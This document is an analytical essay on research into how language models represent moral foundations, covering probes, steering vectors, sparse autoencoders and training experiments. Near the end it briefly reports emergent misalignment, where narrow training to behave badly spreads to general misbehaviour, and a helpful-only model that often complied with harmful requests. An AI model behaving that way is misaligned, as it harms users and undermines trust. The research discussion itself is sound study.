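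The splitting of care and authority into several features does not by itself support pluralism. If such a split were enough to show separate moral concerns, then bullying and injury would be two concerns, and care would not be a foundation at all. An autoencoder with 131,000 features can have separate ones for school shootings and oil spills, while a smaller one might have to combine them. An autoencoder would presumably also divide food into recipes, diets and restaurants. To learn anything about morality in particular, the researchers would need to decompose some non-moral concepts in the same way and show that the moral ones divide differently.

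Monists can also accept the splitting, since Schein and Gray expect a single template to produce many kinds of judgment. Their strongest evidence would be a feature that responds to cruelty, betrayal and defilement but not to equally unpleasant accidents. This search was unlikely to find one, because GPT-5.1 could assign each feature only to one of the five foundations or to none.

### A hierarchy that fits the theory

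A third group, Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), reports in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* that several mid-sized models arrange the foundations in a hierarchy consistent with moral foundations theory. The foundations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, and activations in those layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

They used representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by measuring whether items that are alike in one are also alike in the other. For instance, it can test whether two stories that produce similar activations in a model also produce similar responses in people's brains. The middle layers matched activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, better than other layers did.

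This result may conflict less with the three clusters than it seems, because a hierarchy can be consistent with the theory even if another arrangement fits better. For the five original foundations, Reblitz-Richardson's cosines are slightly higher within the theory's groups than between them, but a different grouping fits better. Karami and colleagues also report that individual foundations correspond to dimensions at right angles to one another. This isn't evidence that the foundations are independent, because the method they used, partial least squares correlation, always produces such dimensions.

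The match to brain activity is hard to interpret. According to UC Santa Barbara, the brain-imaging study by Hopp and colleagues found that the posterior cingulate was among the regions that distinguished moral violations of every kind from breaches of convention. A model could therefore resemble this region partly because both separate moral from non-moral stories. General skill with language may also contribute. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) tested BERT and similar models and found that the larger ones generally did better both on an ethics benchmark and at matching brain activity.

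Researchers have also not settled how the human brain groups moral concerns. Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026), in *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, scanned people while they watched a film full of moral events, and had other people rate the film moment by moment on twenty moral dimensions. The ratings fell into four groups, which matches neither the theory's five foundations nor its two larger groups.

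### From models back to people

Yu and colleagues treat the separation of the foundations as support for pluralism, despite the caution in their appendix. Yet they attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, and training could then also explain the separation. Their explanation also fits the base models poorly, because fairness was closer to authority than to care in six of the seven, and none of them had yet been trained to comply with requests.

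A bigger difficulty is that the researchers took their categories from the theory. They prompted gpt-5-mini to write vignettes about emotional harm between strangers, leaving out physical harm, authority roles and conflicts between groups. This is a sensible way to get clean examples of each foundation, but it also means that a model can separate care from authority by whether a story includes an authority role. The Reddit annotators and GPT-5.1 sorted their material by the same foundations. If the researchers had instead sorted wrongs by where they happen, they would almost certainly have found one direction for wrongs at work and another for wrongs at home, but this would not show that people have a separate moral sense for each place.

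Because moral violations are usually more serious than bad manners, contrasting them with breaches of social convention probably builds seriousness into every foundation's direction. Yu and colleagues checked for a related confound by scoring the vignettes with a program that rates the emotional tone of words. Loyalty vignettes were more positive on average than breaches of convention (0.21 against 0.01), and authority vignettes were more negative (−0.19), so they argue that the directions don't all reflect negative feeling. But the program rates the words rather than the acts they describe, so it would score a sentence about a soldier who happily celebrates with the enemy as cheerful. Convention can also overlap with a foundation. In the tuned version of the smaller Llama model, fairness was hard to separate from the social-norm baseline, perhaps because acts like skipping a line are rude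 as well as unfair.

The models' training text probably also includes descriptions of moral foundations theory, but the three clusters seem to come from other text. If the models had learned the arrangement from those descriptions, care should lie near fairness, and sanctity near loyalty and authority. Neither is true in most of the models. The descriptions could still have helped the models distinguish the five foundations. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before 2004, when Haidt and Joseph proposed the foundations.

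Even without these problems, separate directions would be weak evidence about which theory is true of people, because we would expect them under either theory. Suppose a psychologist considers monism and pluralism equally likely, and thinks a model would develop separate directions with a probability of 95% if pluralism were true and 90% if monism were true. Finding separate directions should then raise the psychologist's probability of pluralism from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

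The results may be more relevant to where moral concerns come from. According to moral foundations theory, evolution prepared the mind to learn certain concerns. Language models have no such preparation, yet they learn to distinguish the foundations to some extent from text alone. So an adult's ability to distinguish them doesn't show that the distinctions are innate. This is only a modest point against the theory, since the people who wrote the text may have had innate concerns that shaped what they wrote.

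The geometry of a model's activations can even be a poor guide to its judgments. Li and colleagues trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgments with direct preference optimization, a standard method that teaches a model to favor one answer over another. The models soon chose the right judgment 69% to 78% of the time, but the similarities among their activations matched the human judgments no better than before. When they instead trained the activations to match the human judgments, the match improved from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but the models' answers improved only slightly or not at all.

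## Whether steering one moral concept moves the others

Unlike a successful probe, steering can show whether a model uses its representation of loyalty when it judges an act. But the result can still mislead, because a vector may raise the score for its own concept through something it shares with neighboring concepts, as Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*.

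Suppose a researcher steers two models, first with a loyalty vector and then with a care vector, and measures how the models' loyalty and care scores change each time.

| Vector added | Model A: loyalty | Model A: care | Model B: loyalty | Model B: care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| Care | +0.01 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

Each vector raises the score for its own concept by 0.30 in both models, so a researcher who measured nothing else could not tell the models apart. Xu and Sun therefore compare each vector with a competitor built in the same way. If $Y_t$ is the score for the target concept, $v_t$ the target's vector and $v_c$ the competitor's, the vector's specificity is

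$$Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_c).$$

For loyalty, this difference is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29 in model A and 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03 in model B. Model A shows a clean dissociation because the researcher can change either loyalty or care with little effect on the other. In model B, the two vectors have nearly the same effects.

Neither pattern would settle the dispute by itself. For model A, researchers would also need ratings of harm, since a model that gives lower ratings of betrayal may also give lower ratings of harm. In model B, the vectors might share a component for badness in general, or just for agreeing with statements, rather than one for harm.

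### Steering the five foundations

Yu and colleagues steered all 14 of their models with the vectors they had computed by contrasting each foundation with social convention. They added or subtracted a vector at the last token of the prompt, at strengths of up to 20% of an activation's usual length in that layer. Each model then rated the items of the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

For each model and foundation, the researchers searched every layer for those where the foundation's score rose almost linearly with steering strength, and kept the one with the steepest rise. They found a suitable layer for 68 of the 70 combinations, all except care and authority in the tuned Qwen3 model.

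This result is weaker than it sounds. Small pushes in any direction often produce a nearly straight-line response, and a model with 32 layers gives 32 chances to find a response that slopes the right way. If a random vector had a one-in-four chance of passing the test at each layer, and the layers were independent, it would fail at all 32 only about once in 10,000 tries. Neighboring layers aren't independent, so the chance of failing at all 32 would be higher, but we can't tell how much higher because Yu and colleagues don't report steering with random vectors.

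The size of the effects is more informative, and it varied widely. The slope was 2.62 in the tuned version of Mistral, so the strongest push would raise a score by about half a point on the five-point scale. In the base version the slope was 0.13, so the same push would raise a score by less than 0.03 points. Tuning also made the smaller Llama model easier to steer, but it made the Qwen models two to four times harder.

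Yu and colleagues report how each vector changed the score for its own foundation but not for the other four, although the questionnaire covers all five, so we can't use their results to tell model A from model B in the example. This is a serious gap because every item is worded in the same direction, so a vector that only made a model more agreeable would raise all five scores.

Adding a loyalty vector made models agree more with statements in favor of loyalty. This direction is also slightly odd, because the vignettes describe violations, so the vector points towards stories about disloyal acts. The effect would make sense if the vector mainly represented the topic of loyalty, as Li and colleagues' results suggest for authority. However, the researchers preferred layers where the score rose, so the choice of layer may have produced this pattern.

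In four models, Yu and colleagues also steered with sparse autoencoder features. For each foundation, they added up the directions of the ten features closest to its vector and scaled the sum to length 1. Steering with this sum had a larger effect than steering with the whole vector in 17 of 20 cases. The difference mattered most for authority and loyalty in the tuned Llama model, where the whole vectors had very little effect.

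The researchers chose the ten narrow features because they resembled the authority vector, so it isn't surprising that their sum acts like one. The result therefore doesn't show that these features contain the model's concept of authority. Steering with the features also didn't clearly have fewer side effects than steering with the whole vector. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the features lowered the tuned Llama model's score by up to 3.45 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the whole vector at the same strengths.

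### Effects on other values and on politics

Yu and colleagues looked for effects outside the moral foundations using a different vector, which runs from authority vignettes to care vignettes. If the model connects moral concerns with other values as people do, steering it towards care should raise its scores for universalism and benevolence on a standard values questionnaire and lower its scores for tradition and conformity. It should also make the model describe itself as more liberal.

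Each of six value scores moved in the predicted direction in 10 or 11 of the 14 models. The scores are not independent, because two of them combine others on the list. For example, self-transcendence is the average of universalism and benevolence.

The political prediction failed for most models. Only four became more liberal, as predicted, while six became more conservative and four did not measurably change. Yu and colleagues nonetheless say that steering recovered the known link between conservatism and the binding foundations. To explain the mismatch, they suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that tuning discourages chatbots from taking political positions. Tuning could explain the four models that didn't change, since all of them were tuned, but four of the six that became more conservative were base models, which have not had this tuning.

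The shifts in values suggest that steering works, but also that it can have unintended effects. A developer who steered the tuned version of the smaller Llama model from authority towards care would also make it value conformity and tradition less, even if they didn't mean to.

### Spillover between foundations in Llama 3.1

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, report some of the missing effects on other foundations for Llama 3.1. They started with lists of moral words in English and Chinese and had Gemini 3 Pro write pairs of sentences around them. Both sentences in a pair have the same opening, such as "At the animal shelter", but one ends with a virtuous act and the other with a vicious one. The English and Chinese sets together contain 15,222 samples.

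A linear probe sorted the English sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. Its accuracy was 65.6% in the best layer, layer 17, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe's confidence was highest for sanctity, and it often confused loyalty with authority, which roughly fits the distances that Yu and colleagues measured. But many of the sentences contain words like "betrayal", so the probe could have done well by detecting such words.

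Testing probes across languages helps with this problem, since English and Chinese words look nothing alike. Hu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each class in each language and tested it on the other language. Probes for sanctity violations worked well in both directions, while those for unfairness, loyal acts and disobedience worked poorly in both. For several other classes, only one direction worked well. For example, Chinese probes for care were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than English probes were on Chinese.

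The researchers attribute the gap for care to the breadth of *ren*, the Confucian ideal of benevolence. That may be right, but the foundations are also divided differently in the two word lists. In the Chinese list, refusing bribes falls under loyalty, while an English speaker would probably call it honesty or fairness. Still, at least some of the model's representation of the foundations doesn't depend on language, though how much varies by foundation.

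Hu and colleagues built a steering vector for each foundation by subtracting the average activation for its vices from the average for its virtues. They added each vector to the model's activations and recorded how the probe's ten probabilities changed. The care vector raised the probability of caring acts by 0.113 and lowered that of cruel ones by 0.118. The sanctity vector had a larger effect on its own classes, raising the probability of the virtue by 0.313 and lowering that of the vice by 0.188.

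Steering one concept also moved others. The fairness and loyalty vectors both raised the probability of respect for authority, which is consistent with the cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority in the previous section. All five vectors lowered the probability of sanctity violations, which Hu and colleagues take to mean that all virtue requires some distance from degradation.

This result counts slightly against harm-based monism, because if harm were common to all wrongs, we might have expected cruelty to be the vice that every vector suppressed. But the list of words for sanctity violations includes "sin" and "depraved", which people use for many kinds of wrong, and Gray and Keeney have argued that "impure" means little more than "immoral". The list may therefore have captured general condemnation rather than sanctity violations in particular. The ten probabilities must also add up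 to 1, so when a vector raises some, others must fall.

A bigger limitation is that these effects are changes in a probe's output, not in what the model writes. The vectors came from layer 17, where the probe also worked best. If the researchers read the probe in that same layer, the spillover reflects only the angles between the vectors and the probe's weights, not how later layers use the vectors.

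Hu and colleagues tested behavior, but their test can't show whether steering one moral foundation affects the others. They had the model continue short openings related to each foundation, and GPT-5 judged each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral.

| Vector | Virtuous at strength −2 | Virtuous without steering | Virtuous at strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
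| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

The vectors clearly affect how virtuous the model's writing is, although loyalty peaked at 69% at half strength and then fell. We can't tell whether they affect *which* virtue it shows. In one example, a coach berates a losing team as "losers" without steering, but tells the players to work together when the loyalty vector is applied. A care vector might have made the coach just as supportive. Testing this would require trying every vector on every foundation's openings.

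When prompted to put the vectors into words, the model produced descriptions that did not always match the labels. It described the authority vector as justice, and the sanctity vector as the principles of doing good and doing no harm. These are single examples from different layers, so the second description offers monism limited support at most.

### Rival ethical theories

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on ethical theories such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. These theories are philosophers' accounts of what makes an act right, whereas a moral foundation is a kind of concern that may lead people to condemn an act. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both condemn cruelty, for different reasons. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about whether moral judgment rests on harm, but they do test whether a vector built for one moral concept controls that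 concept.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) first probed six models using ETHICS, a collection of scenarios in five groups: deontology (rules), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In each model, they trained a probe on one group and tested it on the others. If the models represented only a single line from good to bad, a probe trained on any group should work on all five.

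A probe for one moral theory did not reliably work on scenarios about another. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe was right about 67% of the time on the virtue scenarios, but a commonsense probe was right only 51% of the time on the justice scenarios, where chance is 50%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have partly separate representations of the theories.

The groups also involve different tasks, however. The virtue scenarios are about whether a trait describes someone's behavior, while the utilitarian ones are about which of two events is preferable. A probe could fail to transfer because the task changed, even if the model represents goodness the same way in both. Further checks by Xu and colleagues support this suspicion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' answers often changed. Steering along the probes' directions made the models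 favor option A or option B, but did not make their ethical answers more accurate. So the probes had at least partly learned the format of the test.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also tests interventions, across 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a small shared subspace that represents endorsement. One system's direction could largely replace another's, which cosines alone could not have shown, though substitution worked better for some systems than for others. The subspace was already present in base models, and the first stage of tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reshaped it more than later preference training did.

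### A test with a competitor as the control

Xu and Sun studied how interchangeable such vectors are in three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a set of moral dilemmas twice, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once with a definition of Kantian ethics and an instruction to apply it. They averaged the difference in activations between the two prompts to get a Kantian vector, and built a utilitarian vector the same way.

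The test used eight new dilemmas. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far it applied Kantian reasoning and one for utilitarian reasoning. Xu and Sun decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.08, would be too small to be useful. They also tried random vectors, and used plain instructions to check that the scores could distinguish the theories.

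The instructions separated the two theories well. Asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.74 to 0.98 on average. Steering did not separate the theories, as all six combinations of method and strength fell below 1/12 in all three models. When the researchers repeated one combination on 24 more dilemmas, its average specificity over all 32 was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

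At the higher steering strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers in 5% of comparisons in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, the shared answer almost always differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the model's answer in the same way. This evidence doesn't depend on the scoring, which matters because Kantian scores from a second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed only weakly with the first evaluator's. The second evaluator's scores still led to the same conclusion for every combination it checked.

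Why were the vectors interchangeable? Xu and Sun split them into a shared part $s$ and a part $d$ that separates the theories:

$$v_{\text{Kant}} = s + d, \qquad v_{\text{util}} = s - d.$$

If the vectors have equal length and a cosine of $c$, then $d$ accounts for a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. Here $c$ was 0.85 to 0.90, so $d$ accounted for 5% to 8%. The rest pointed in much the same direction as a vector for the instruction to apply *some* ethical framework, without naming one, so the "Kantian" vector mostly represented a general instruction to use ethical theory.

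Steering with $d$ alone worked better, but at its natural strength it recovered only about a tenth of the effect of the instructions, no more than a random vector as long as the full framework vectors did. At higher strengths it recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect before the answers became noticeably less coherent or accurate.

A few variations passed the 1/12 threshold. In OLMo, one pair of vectors reached 0.12, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more. To check that their method could find a real difference, the researchers also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice their natural strength, these reached 0.22 to 0.28 in the three models, and each moved answers towards its own tone.

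### Whether the result applies to moral foundations

The comparison with tone suggests that vectors for moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, may be less interchangeable than those for ethical theories, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. The vectors for optimism and pessimism had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, so between 25% and 40% of their squared length distinguished them. Reblitz-Richardson's foundation directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which gives 37%, within the range for tone.

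But foundation vectors built in other ways could overlap more. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the published vignettes with one common set of neutral sentences, the vectors' average cosine was 0.62, which would leave only 19%. Yu and colleagues also compare every foundation with one common set, breaches of social convention, so their vectors may share a large component.

We therefore don't know whether their 68 successes resemble the tones or the theories. Finding out would be fairly easy, because the researchers already have the vectors and the questionnaire. They would only need to record how steering with the care vector changes the loyalty score, and do the same for the other 19 pairings of a vector with a different foundation's score. To test harm-based monism, they should also ask the steered models how harmful various disloyal and impure acts are.

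### Narrow training that spreads

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights, and it can affect behavior on tasks unlike the training examples. Training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way.

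They began with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would often comply with harmful requests. They wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles. Three express consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth describes an assistant that is subordinate to humans. Another language model criticized and rewrote answers to harmful requests according to each constitution. The researchers then trained a new model for each constitution on 500 of its rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

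The researchers trained some models on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on requests involving harassment or only on requests involving illegal acts. From these narrower sets, they removed requests that also belonged to a category they wanted to hold back for testing. Under all four constitutions, the narrowly trained models became safer than the original model, both across a general safety benchmark and in the held-back categories.

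The spread doesn't show that one concept underlies all of a model's moral judgments. Harassment and weapons are both harmful, so a harm-based monist might say that the models had learned to avoid harm. But the models may only have learned to refuse suspicious requests, and the benchmark doesn't test concerns such as loyalty or purity.

The results of a second test are harder to explain by refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they endorsed general moral statements, for example that people have a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. The models tended to endorse the theory behind their constitution, even after narrow training. Those trained on consequentialist answers, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones. So training on answers about a single kind of harmful request changed what the models said about ethics in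 general.

Training therefore separated two families of theory that Xu and Sun could not separate by steering. The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is inexact. But plain instructions also succeeded, and together these results suggest that models can distinguish the theories and that adding a single vector is a poor way to select one.

Del Pinal and colleagues explain the spread by supposing that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that further training selects one of them. If so, a developer who trains a model to have one value may also give it other traits of the characters who typically hold that value.

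### Changing one value alone

The developer described at the start wants a model to defer less to people in authority without becoming less kind. These studies give some reason to think the model would stay as kind. Care lies far from authority in most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied, and the spillover onto authority that Hu and colleagues highlight came from fairness and loyalty. Fairness and loyalty are therefore the greater concern, since making a model judge disobedience less harshly might also make it judge cheating or betrayal less harshly.

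One precaution is to remove the overlap before steering. If $a$ is the authority direction and $f$ the fairness direction, both of length 1, the developer can steer with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot f)\,f,$$

which is at right angles to fairness. This costs little when the directions are fairly distinct. With the cosine of 0.29 that Reblitz-Richardson found between fairness and authority, $a'$ keeps 96% of its length. With a cosine of 0.9, as for Kantian and utilitarian vectors, it would keep only 44%, and the developer would have to push harder to get the same effect, with more risk of damaging the model's answers. Later layers can also mix the two concepts again, so the developer still has to measure what happens to fairness.

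Steering may be a weak tool for this edit. In the tuned version of the smaller Llama model, the authority vector had the smallest effect of the five vectors, less than a fifth that of the care vector. An explicit instruction might work better, since instructions separated the ethical theories well, but nobody has run the same comparison for moral foundations.

Whatever the method, the developer should build a loyalty edit the same way and measure how much it reduces deference. If it reduces deference as much as the authority edit does, the authority edit isn't specific to authority. A developer who retrains the model should also test it on subjects unrelated to bosses or rules, because Del Pinal and colleagues found that narrow training had unexpected effects there.
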